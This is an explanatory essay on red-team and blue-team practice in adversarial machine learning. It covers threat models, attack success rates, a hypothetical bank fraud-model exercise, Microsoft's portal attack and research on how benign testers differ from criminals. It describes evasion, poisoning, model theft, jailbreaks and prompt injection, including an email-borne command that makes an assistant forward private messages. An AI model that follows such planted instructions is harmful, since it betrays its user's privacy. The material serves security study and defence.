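# Red-team and blue-team exercises in adversarial machine learning, and the shortage of experience with real malicious attacks

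## Red teams, blue teams and attacks on machine learning

In computer security, a red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that simulates an attacker with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. A blue team tries to prevent attacks, detect the ones that get through and respond to them. Armies used this arrangement first, and security agencies and companies later adopted it. It has since spread to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Someone proposes a defence, someone attacks it, and a paper reports how often the attacks worked.

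Nearly all the attackers in those papers are researchers. They want to improve the system or publish a paper, and they gain nothing if a stranger loses money. When a defence passes their tests, the result may show a great deal about how it would fare against malicious attackers, since an attack that works for a researcher will usually work for a thief as well, but it may show little if thieves try things that researchers never think of or don't bother with.

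### Where red teams come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The phrase "red team" came later, from the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using it formally by the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States.

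Red teaming came to computing through time-sharing, a history that MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) tell in detail in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. Earlier machines ran one user's job at a time, but a time-sharing machine held several users' programs in memory at once, and those users sat at terminals out of the operators' sight. At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, told the audience to treat every program, and by extension every user, as hostile. By then the RAND Corporation, a think tank that also ran war games for the government, had carried out some penetration studies, which were experiments in getting around the controls of early time-sharing systems. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson reported to the US Air Force that "tiger teams", an early name for red teams, had succeeded every time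 they tried to defeat the security controls of an existing system.

This record is less informative about motive than it looks. A tiger team that gets in has proved that there is a way in, whoever its members are and whatever they want. If a team had failed, the Air Force would have learned only that those people did not find a way in during the time they had. A team's good intentions therefore matter only when its attack fails, and a defence's reputation depends on failed attacks.

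The military noticed fairly early that a simulated enemy can be a poor copy of the real one. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". The failures it listed include red teams that miss the adversary's culture and produce a mirror image of their own side. It also described the war game in which the Japanese navy rehearsed the 1942 Battle of Midway. Someone asked how the carrier force would react if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, but the answer was vague and nobody followed it up. In the battle, enemy carriers did appear on its flank. The admiral who presided over the game had also set aside umpires' rulings that went against his side.

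### What the two teams do, and what only looks like it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, keeps a glossary of official security terms. By the definition in NIST's *red team* entry, the attackers have two jobs: to demonstrate what a successful attack would do to the organisation, and to demonstrate which of the blue team's defences work in operation. NIST's *blue team* entry adds the conditions of a proper exercise. The defenders typically hold out over a significant period, in a setting that resembles real operations, under rules that a neutral white team referees. (Midway is a fair illustration of why anyone would want a neutral referee.)

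People also use "red-teaming" for several other activities, and what we can conclude from a passed test depends on which activity it was. For example, a payments company might have a machine-learning model that flags fraudulent transfers.

In a penetration test, the company hires experts to find holes in an agreed set of systems. The staff usually know about it, and the result is a list of vulnerabilities. In a red-team exercise, somebody plays an attacker with a goal, such as getting money out unnoticed, and may go through the model, a gullible employee or a badly configured server, whichever is easiest. The blue team usually gets no warning, so the exercise tests whether it notices the attack and how it responds. Feffer and colleagues make roughly this distinction. In their account, red-teamers model an adversary and map vulnerabilities from that adversary's side, while penetration testers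 look for vulnerabilities directly.

Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise that copies the known goals, resources and methods of a particular kind of attacker, such as a fraud ring that has hit three similar companies and always tests stolen cards with tiny purchases first. Security teams learn these details from threat intelligence, which is evidence about real attackers' activity gathered from incidents and monitoring. Without that evidence, a team can still attack the system, but it has to make up the attacker's goals, resources and methods.

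Another practice is to run single attacks one after another. The company's engineers take five hundred fraudulent transfers, alter each one slightly, feed them to the model and count how many pass. In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk by members of Google's and DeepMind's red teams, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues call this adversarial testing and distinguish it from red-teaming. They describe adversarial testing as typically narrow in scope, such as prompting a model for toxic output. A red-team exercise runs a whole attack scenario and must specify who the attacker is and what their goals and capabilities are. Their example is a crime group that mounts coordinated attacks to get past a machine-learning system for preventing abuse.

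Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) define the terms differently in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, where they treat adversary emulation as the defining feature of all red-teaming. That seems too strict a description of what red teams have done. The Defense Science Board counted teams that were free to look for any weakness as red teams, and considered one of them, the US Navy's long-running programme on the security of its missile submarines, a success. That programme judged threats by physics and operational realities, and did not consider cultural differences between adversaries.

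Another of the board's examples was even further from emulation, because the teams involved were not imitating a known enemy. An earlier task force had worried that missile-defence planners were neglecting relatively unsophisticated countermeasures. In response, the missile-defence organisation asked small groups of young officers and civilians, with recent engineering degrees and no classified information, to beat the system using commercial electronics and standard machine tools. Several of the devices they built were later demonstrated in flight tests. The teams were useful because, as non-specialists, they did not attack the system the way a specialist would.

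### Five attacks on machine learning

A spam filter illustrates two attacks in the research literature, evasion and poisoning. Evasion means altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, without changing the model. For example, a spammer pads an advertisement with harmless words until the filter classes it as ordinary mail. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. For example, the spammer opens thousands of accounts and marks junk as legitimate so that the next version of the filter lets it through.

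Model theft means obtaining a model, or a working copy of one, without the owner's consent. A competitor might send a commercial model a very large number of queries and train its own system on the answers, which saves the expense of gathering training data.

The remaining two apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer forbids, for example by presenting the request as role-play. A prompt injection is instructions planted in material that a model reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a stranger hides a command in an email, and the assistant that summarises the user's inbox forwards private messages to the stranger.

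Usage is inconsistent here too. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, in a slide presentation, puts prompt injection and jailbreaking under a single heading. It is better to keep them apart, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case, where they may never learn that anything happened. Brunner and colleagues likewise distinguish users who deliberately manipulate a model's output from outsiders who compromise a model that then sits between the user and the application.

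### Threat models and access

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. Researchers often add strategy to goal, knowledge and capability as a fourth part of the threat model. Strategy is the plan that such an attacker would follow.

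The spammer's goal might be to land an advertisement in as many inboxes as possible for less than the advertisement earns. The spammer has never seen the filter's code, but knows where test messages end up from owning a few accounts with the same email provider. The spammer's capabilities include control over the text and the sending address, but not over the provider's servers. The strategy is then to send variants to those accounts, keep the ones that arrive, and stop when the campaign no longer pays.

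Changing one part of the threat model changes which test is appropriate. If the spammer can also report messages as "not spam", poisoning becomes possible. If the goal is to get one message to one executive, cost per message hardly matters and a patient attacker might spend a week on the wording. Passing a test under the original threat model does not show that a defence would work in either of these cases.

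A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev also lists grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's output, and then adjust the input in the most damaging direction. Without the weights, the attacker has to work by trial and error, and every query uses resources and may reveal the attacker.

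Testers often give themselves more knowledge than a real attacker is likely to have, which is reasonable because a secret design may later leak. *Keep telling yourself*, from the US government laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, explains that the laboratory's red team assumes attackers can learn how a system is designed. When developers publish a model's weights, testers don't need to make this assumption, since everyone who downloads the model has white-box access. But access is only one part of the threat model, and testers can't learn from it what a malicious person would want from the system or would bother to try.

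### Counting successes

Most studies summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target tasks on which an attack works. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester has 100 requests that a chatbot should refuse and makes ten attempts at each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. If the 50 successes fell on 50 different requests, the rate per task is 50 / 100, or 50%. If all ten attempts succeeded on each of five requests, the rate per task is 5%. Readers therefore need to know what a study counted, because the same chatbot can look robust by one measure and weak by the other.

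An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent. A filter that stops one wording will often stop similar ones, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it. Even so, a system with a 1% attack success rate may be safe against someone who tries once but have little protection against someone who keeps trying for an afternoon.

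Every such rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose to run. The same defence can score well on a static test set, which is a fixed collection of known attacks, and badly against an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that particular defence.

### Who counts as malicious

A benign tester attacks a system to study or improve it and does not profit from the harm, while a malicious attacker does so to gain from it or to do harm. The distinction depends only on purpose, not on the attacker's skill or the secrecy of the methods. Sandia's testers used only attacks that were already public, announced them in advance, and still broke in. A criminal could have found the same attacks in the same places. A salaried tester counts as benign because the pay is for the test and doesn't depend on whether anyone gets hurt.

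Some people fit neither description well. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun and posts the method online is not seriously studying the system and makes no money from what readers do with the method. A person can also change sides without learning any new techniques. So if purpose affects what a test can find, it must do so indirectly, through the targets people pick, the effort they think worthwhile, the rules they feel bound by and the point at which they stop.

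## What the security exercise becomes when the target is a model

A full security exercise has roughly seven stages. The red team and the system's owner first agree on scope and rules. The red team then gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), looks for weaknesses, and exploits the promising ones. Meanwhile, the blue team tries to detect the attack and respond to it. Afterwards, the red team reports what it did, and the owner repairs what it can.

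Most published attacks on machine learning cover little of a security exercise beyond the exploiting. This makes it hard to learn about attackers' purposes, because attackers pick their targets during reconnaissance and often decide whether to give up only after a blue team starts to respond. A study without those stages is unlikely to show whether a thief would have behaved differently from a researcher.

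### One fraud model, tested twice

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to give every outgoing transfer a score between 0 and 1. Any transfer that scores above 0.9 is held until an employee has checked it. The bank hires a red team to try to move £50,000 of the bank's own money out of test accounts within a month without anyone stopping it.

The red team and the company first sign rules of engagement, which set out what the team may do. The team may telephone the call centre, but it may not threaten staff or touch a customer's money. Three managers know about the exercise, but the fraud analysts, who are the blue team, do not.

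The red team spends the first week on reconnaissance. It opens ordinary accounts, sends small transfers and notes which ones the bank holds. It also rings the call centre with innocent questions and learns that a customer can register a "trusted" payee by phone. The team finds two weaknesses. A large transfer scores lower if the account has already paid the same recipient a few small sums, and a transfer to a trusted payee bypasses the model.

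The team tries both. It gets £6,000 out in small payments before an analyst notices several new accounts paying one recipient and freezes them all. It moves the other £44,000 out through trusted payees, and nobody notices. The bank changes its telephone procedure within a day of receiving the report. Retraining the model takes two months, after which the red team returns to test whether the small payments still work.

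Suppose researchers want to publish a paper on the same kind of model. They have no bank to work with, so they download a public collection of card transactions with the frauds already labelled and train a model of the sort that banks use. They add a defence from an earlier paper and leave it unchanged. Then they take 1,000 fraudulent transactions that the model catches and run a program that alters each one's recorded details, within a fixed limit, to try to bring its score below the threshold. The program succeeds on 800, so they report an attack success rate of 80%. They compare this with the rates for other defences and suggest an improvement for someone to try next.

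The paper's experiment has advantages over the bank's exercise, which happened once, with one team. Anyone can repeat the experiment, and the researchers can use it to test ten defences in a few days.

But the 80% is a poor guide to how much money the bank would lose. Suppose the blue team freezes a thief's account the first time the model catches a transfer, and each transfer has an independent 80% chance of getting past the model. The chance that ten in a row get through is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and on average four get through before one is caught. A thief who needs ten transfers would usually fail, even against a model that looks hopeless in the paper. Yet a defence that cut the 80% to zero would not have saved any of the £44,000 that left through trusted payees.

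The program may also have altered details that a thief can't, such as the age of the account, which changes only with time.

### What 168 papers left out

Sinha and colleagues compared which stages of an engagement were covered in 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming ordinary computer systems. None of the AI papers reported the pre-engagement stage, in which the two sides settle scope and rules. None reported scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. The papers on ordinary systems covered the stages better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component, whereas all 99 AI papers did.

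The figures come from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a systematic review that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published in 2025. Six of its seven authors also wrote the later comparison, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, pick out two criticisms from the review, that AI red teams attack the model but neglect the system around it, and that they don't connect their attacks to real-world harm. The review describes a tendency "to optimize attack efficiency, often without thorough consideration of real-world impact". *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at direct prompt attacks, in which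 the tester types the attack into the model.

Some of this contrast probably comes from the comparison itself. A paper that attacks no AI component would hardly count as AI red-teaming, so it is less striking that all 99 papers attack one. A researcher who attacks a downloaded model on their own computer also has no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan. And papers are a poor guide to what companies do privately. Still, the review shows that a reader of this literature will learn a great deal about how to make models misbehave and almost nothing about how an attacker would reach them or what would happen next.

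### Finding a way to the model

At least one company, Microsoft, had already run a red-team exercise closer to the bank's. Anderson (2021), who worked there, drew lessons from it in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. The journalist Robert Lemos described the steps in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*.

The target was a web portal for requesting computing resources, where a machine-learning model decided which physical machine would run each job. The red team started with valid login details, assuming that a real attacker could get some by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. Once inside, the team found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the model's data-collection process.

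This was enough to build a rough copy. Anderson called it a "poor man's" replica, probably not identical to the real model, but good enough for practice. The team used it to find requests that would make the model overload one machine. Then it logged in through a different account, made those requests and ran programs that used a lot of processor time and memory. Other jobs on the same machine lost service.

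A typical paper would have started with the copy of the model, since researchers often assume that the attacker has one. The assumption is a sensible precaution, but it skips the stage at which Microsoft could have stopped this attack most easily, by restricting who could read the training data. Anderson concluded that traditional measures such as access control and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning. He also recommended sanity checks on the model's decisions, such as checking that it doesn't allocate more resources than a machine has, though neither these checks nor the traditional measures make the model itself harder to fool.

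No one acts as the blue team in the published account, but the possibility of being caught still affected what the attackers did. Anderson explained that working offline was important because the team didn't know what logging and monitoring surrounded the live model. A researcher with unlimited, unmonitored access to a model has no reason to build a practice copy, and so would never discover that the training data was readable.

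The tools a team brings have a similar effect. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of a red team hired to get into a bank. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the doors, but they look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. Likewise, a team that brings only a program for altering transactions will test the fraud model but won't phone the call centre.

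### Rules of engagement without a host

In conventional security, the rules of engagement help prevent accidents. According to Sinha and colleagues, they also fix the scope, the threat model and the legal position, and determine who will disclose a vulnerability and when the red team may publish. The owner must give reasonable legal protection to good-faith testers and work on the repair. The red team must keep within the agreed bounds, stick to the chosen threat model and demonstrate the weakness it has found.

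Much AI red-teaming has no such agreement because it has no host. An outside researcher who attacks a commercial chatbot does so under the provider's ordinary usage policy, and Sinha and colleagues point out that these policies often don't protect good-faith security research. Researchers, for their part, don't always follow the custom of responsible disclosure, which means telling the owner about a flaw before telling the public. By Adversa AI's count, only 8 of the 99 AI papers reported doing so.

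Even when researchers disclose a flaw to one vendor, others may not hear about it. Sinha and colleagues describe a team that found a way to make a chatbot reproduce its training data and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Conventional security has organisations that pass such warnings between vendors, and better coordination like this might have prevented the repeat.

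The two sides also have to agree on scope, and when the target is a model, it is easy to choose a narrow one. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish micro-level red-teaming, which tests the model, from macro-level red-teaming, which covers the whole system from the first proposal to retirement. At the macro level, a red team might begin by asking whether the problem needs AI. Most people now use the term "red-teaming" for something much narrower, but the bank would have benefited from asking, before it bought the model, which transfers would never pass through it.

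Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible view after red-teaming more than 100 of Microsoft's generative AI products. The first of their eight lessons is to understand what the system can do and where people will apply it. The same model might draft birthday messages in one product and approve loans in another, and an attacker would want different things from each.

### An opponent who doesn't move

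In most papers the researchers finish the defence before the attack starts and don't change it afterwards. An attacker can then try thousands of variations without anyone blocking the account, which makes the defence look weaker than it would be in use. But if the researchers only replay a static test set, the attack can't adapt either, and the defence looks stronger than it is. So a reader can't correct for the missing blue team by adjusting every published figure in the same direction.

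Part of the reason is that the blue team's job changes when the target is a model. In *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) tried to adapt the colour scheme used by security teams. Their yellow team builds the model, the red team attacks it, and the blue team proposes protections by choosing software libraries, datasets and model designs. This is mostly design work done before release, whereas a bank's blue team would be the analysts watching transfers as they happen. Kalin and colleagues also want developers to monitor incoming data for signs of attack during the maintenance stage and ban the attackers, but they don't describe anyone trying this against a live red team.

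Walsh and colleagues set two teams against each other in a wargame about a swarm of AI-controlled drones guarding a military base. The blue team listed the losses it had to prevent, traced how the system's decisions could lead to them, and chose its protections. The red team used a similar method with incomplete knowledge of the system. Both teams identified the same four losses, but the blue team ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team ranked loss of sensitive information first.

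The red team came up with 21 attacks. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of them (52%), and 10 (48%) were at least partly successful. A plan to disguise intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders had given their own side machine-readable tags. Another plan relied on the fact that the drones flew off to investigate anything ambiguous. The attackers would create ambiguous signals in one place and approach from another, and the blue team had no defense against this.

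The exercise was small and apparently done on paper. When the red team proposed wearing printed patterns that confuse image recognition, the organisers could only conclude that the idea needed testing in practice. The 48% is therefore a judgement about plans and isn't comparable to an attack success rate from an experiment. But tests of a single model tend to miss attacks like the decoy, because the drone can end up in the wrong place even if the image-recognition model works perfectly.

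### Red and blue in the same chair

Companies that have both teams don't always keep them separate. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. In several organisations, the same people or units did both the red-team and blue-team work. One safety researcher's day involved reading about new threats, then planning and simulating attacks, and finally writing up suggested improvements for other departments.

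There are good reasons to combine attack and defence. Someone who has just broken a system often knows best how to mend it, and small companies can't afford two teams. Conventional security also has a respectable version, called purple teaming, in which the two sides share what they learn. But the tester's knowledge of the defence can narrow the attack. One interviewee told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model lean towards attacks suggested by that training and become less creative. A manager told another participant's team to avoid any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption seems risky, since checking whether they did fix it is a large part of a red team's job.

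Timing and pressure from managers caused more trouble. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before public release, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that they should let the blue team win. In another company, the red team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The managers had liked the team's early fake disaster reports and thought they might work as publicity, but they ordered the team to stop when they understood the flaw, which the defenders had no means of fixing. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said.

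The teams were also often unequal. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Elsewhere the exercise had become a checklist. One outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive keywords compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them.

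Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, all in one country, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. But the interviews do reveal several ways a company can hold a red-team exercise, report that the system passed, and learn very little. In the weather case, a final report could truthfully have said that the attacks had stopped.

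Majumdar and colleagues recommend a dedicated blue team that works with the red team for the whole life of a system. Findings would then arrive while the system was still easy to change, but this wouldn't stop a manager from deciding in advance which team should win. Security exercises use a neutral white team to guard against that, and someone in that role would need enough authority to overrule the product's managers.

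### Reporting a flaw that nobody can patch

At the end of a conventional exercise, the red team describes each weakness precisely enough for an engineer to reproduce and fix it. Reports on AI systems are less uniform. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Ji and Shea-Blymyer attribute this to the work being qualitative and heavily dependent on context. They argue that this leaves a gap between what the reports contain and what the field needs to improve. An attack success rate doesn't fill the gap. If the bank reads that 80% of altered transactions got past its model, it knows that it has a problem but not what to change.

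A weakness in a model often can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. A conventional software vulnerability tends to come from a specific mistake, such as a program failing to check its input, and a few new lines of code will usually remove it. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with evasion attacks on image classifiers, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress towards robustness. The weakness there comes from what the model learned, which is spread over a very large number of weights.

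Developers can retrain the model, but Kalin and colleagues observe that the security patch may then look a lot like a new model, which makes the old test results less reliable. A bank can fix its telephone procedure without invalidating what the red team learned about the rest of the bank, but retraining its fraud model on examples of the small-payments trick may change how the model scores other transfers, including some that it used to catch. The red team therefore has to repeat its earlier attacks as well as the one that prompted the repair.

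Bullwinkel and colleagues accept this and recommend doing it on purpose. In a passage that SC Media quotes, they propose "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of red-teaming and mitigation until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. The aim is to keep making the system harder to attack successfully, though they don't expect the process to guarantee security.

Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security has permanent flaws too. One is Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Another is in the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between the networks that make up the internet. The protocol is insecure by design, but too many people depend on it to replace it. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out and add layers of protection around the weak part. For models, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the unpatchable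 weakness as a class, and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability that somebody can act on.

The bank could add another layer of defence, such as a £500 daily limit on payments to any new recipient. The limit would not make the model harder to fool, so it would not change the researchers' 80% figure, but it might well give more protection than any of the ten defences they compared.

### A branch of security, or something else

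People who work on AI red-teaming disagree about whether it is a branch of cyber red-teaming or a different kind of exercise. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is a branch. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is closer to this view. It treats red-teaming as one part of testing AI systems and urges evaluators to build on more than forty years of software testing.

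Sinha and colleagues' best argument is that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the AI or the software. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, may miss the route that a real attacker takes. The bank lost most of its money this way. Sinha and colleagues add that cyber red-teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, each of which brought unfamiliar weaknesses.

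The other side wants separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding them. They worry that adopting security habits would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, the panellist Gavin Klondike says that the practice "incorporates safety, ethics, and system behavior, not just security". They often cite unpredictability, but it seems a weak reason for separation, since it mostly calls for more testing and new tools.

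The better argument is that some of the harms involve no attacker. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on an AI system for psychological therapy. The questionnaires themselves were fine, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the AI sent them. No one had broken in or tricked the model, so a red team would have had no adversary to emulate, and rules of engagement written for a hostile outsider would not have covered the problem. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they advise security teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists for such risks.

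Whether AI red-teaming is a branch of security red-teaming depends on the harm being tested. When a system harms vulnerable users without anyone intending it, the security exercise is a poor template, and those who call AI red-teaming different in kind are right. When an attacker is after profit, the case for treating it as a branch is much stronger, because the model is only one of the things the attacker can target. In practice, it is hard to find people who can do both kinds of testing.

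## Why a benign tester may miss a malicious attack

The argument that benign testers can miss what malicious attackers do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An exercise reveals only the attacks that its red team tries.
2. Benign testers try a different range of attacks from malicious attackers.
3. Too few real attacks are on record to correct that range.
4. A good result therefore shows that a defence resists the attacks tried, and doesn't show that it resists malicious ones.

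Suppose a phishing filter misses 2% of attacks that change a page's code, 5% of those that change its wording, and 60% of those that change its pictures. Researchers who change the code in 70% of their attempts and the wording in 30% will report an attack success rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.9%. Criminals who change the code in 10% of their attempts, the wording in 20% and the pictures in 70% will succeed 0.1 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.7 × 60% of the time, or 43.2%.

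If the researchers knew how often criminals used each kind of attack, they could weight their results to match, but they would still have no figure for pictures, which they never tried. If the filter stopped every kind of attack equally well, the mix wouldn't matter. If criminals mostly used the kinds that the filter stops best, the researchers' figure would understate how well the filter works. So when testers and criminals use different ranges of attacks, the test result is unreliable, but we can't tell from that difference alone whether it is too high or too low.

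### Attacks that nobody tried

Step 1 is less obvious than it sounds, because an exercise often teaches the owner about attacks that nobody ran. For example, Microsoft's red team found that anyone inside the company's portal could read the training data, and closing that hole would also have stopped intruders with quite different plans. Likewise, a filter that has stopped 500 rewordings of a scam will probably stop the next one. Step 1 is plausible only if "attacks" means kinds of attack, and people can disagree about how similar two attacks must be to count as the same kind.

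Mathematical proof is a more serious exception. For some models, researchers can prove that no change to an input within a fixed limit will alter the output, including changes nobody has thought of. This is called certified robustness. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, notes that such guarantees often hold for small models but don't carry over well to larger or more realistic settings. A proof also covers only the changes it describes. Even if a bank proved that small alterations to a transfer's recorded details never change its fraud model's output, a thief could still get around the model by registering a trusted payee over the phone.

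Automated red teams can make far more attempts than people can, but someone still has to decide where they search. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Its developers always let it alter either a single tool response, for example by replacing one search result, or a set of unprivileged files. They also chose its goals and usually decided beforehand where its attack would go.

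Within these limits, the program may well find wording that no human tester would have thought of. But it won't discover that two false search results are more convincing when they agree, or that a phone call to the user would work better than either. Sometimes it also has access to information that a criminal might lack, including a full record of how the target responded and the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text.

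### What researchers chose to attack

Professional testers of AI systems often see their role as imitating criminals. One told Ren and colleagues that the job was "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". Step 2 is a claim about how closely this simulation matches real attacks, and part of the evidence is researchers' choice of targets.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 that proposed or studied attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these 88, 89% considered only deep learning (methods based on neural networks), and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system, and 27% never mentioned costs.

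The survey covered only research papers, so it can't show by itself that criminals were doing something else. But people who send malware and phishing pages have an obvious reason to evade detection, and it would be surprising if only one in twenty malicious attacks had that aim. Images are popular in research partly because there are large public collections of them and anyone can see whether an altered picture still looks like a cat. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that there is nothing wrong with any of the 88 papers individually. The blind spots arise because so many researchers make the same reasonable choices.

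These figures are old, and later counts mostly measure something else. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counted 21 evasion papers on attacks and 4 on defences at two of the same conferences in 2023. Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among the works cited by 16 review papers, with a ratio of about two to one at security conferences. Neither count measures whether the attacks became more like those of criminals. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) is more relevant. It reviews 53 papers on attacks against data in rows and columns, such as a bank's transaction records, and some of them concern finance or cybersecurity. Research outside images therefore exists, but 53 papers is few for a field that has published thousands.

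Researchers have complained about this themselves. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, asked in a talk, "Do we have real attacks yet?" In his slides, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, he marked attacks on whether they had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. He gave ad blocking a tick for all three. He urged his colleagues to look also at content filters and malware detectors, where attackers may get almost no chance to query the model.

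*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a successful attack on a malware-detection system in actual use by changing only a few bytes of a file. The paper recommends that other researchers start from real systems and develop attacks that cause a specific harm, instead of attacking imagined applications. This suggests that most researchers do not yet work this way.

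### What outsiders can actually reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares what published attacks assume with survey answers from industry. Between April and July 2023, the researchers asked 271 people who work on AI systems what an outsider could see, change or query. The comparison covered evasion, poisoning, model theft, backdoors (hidden triggers added during training) and two ways of extracting information about the training data.

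All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems, but researchers had usually assumed that attackers could do more than most systems would allow. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 tested attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases, and for evasion that doesn't require seeing inside the model in 34.6%.

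The number of queries also didn't match. The table compares how many queries 11 black-box evasion attacks needed with how many the respondents' systems allowed. About 19% of respondents didn't answer.

| Queries | Published attacks needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
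| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range where few systems set their limit. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The last three rows add up to about 24% of respondents.

The answers may also understate what attackers can reach. Respondents described the access they knew about, and Microsoft presumably didn't know about the hole its red team found. The sample leaned towards Europe and North America, and practice may have changed since 2023. Still, the survey suggests that researchers often study attackers with better access than most criminals would have. A defence that withstands a well-equipped attacker should also withstand a poorly equipped one, which some people find reassuring, but it is less reassuring if an attacker with only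 20 queries gives up on the model and tries something else.

### Rewards, and a contest about phishing

Researchers get credit for new results. According to Zhang, an attack paper can contribute a new route of attack, a known technique applied to a new target, or a failure under a threat model that nobody had tested. A thief needs an attack that earns more than it costs, whether or not it is new.

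Attackers who want to make money also face problems that researchers can ignore. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that most people who see a spam post don't buy anything, so a spammer has to post a great deal to make money. This usually requires automation, which gives defenders another way to catch the spammer. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about malware in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He said that building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious mark in common costs more than optimising an attack against the model. A paper can succeed without such a tool because no defender will later try to recognise its attacks.

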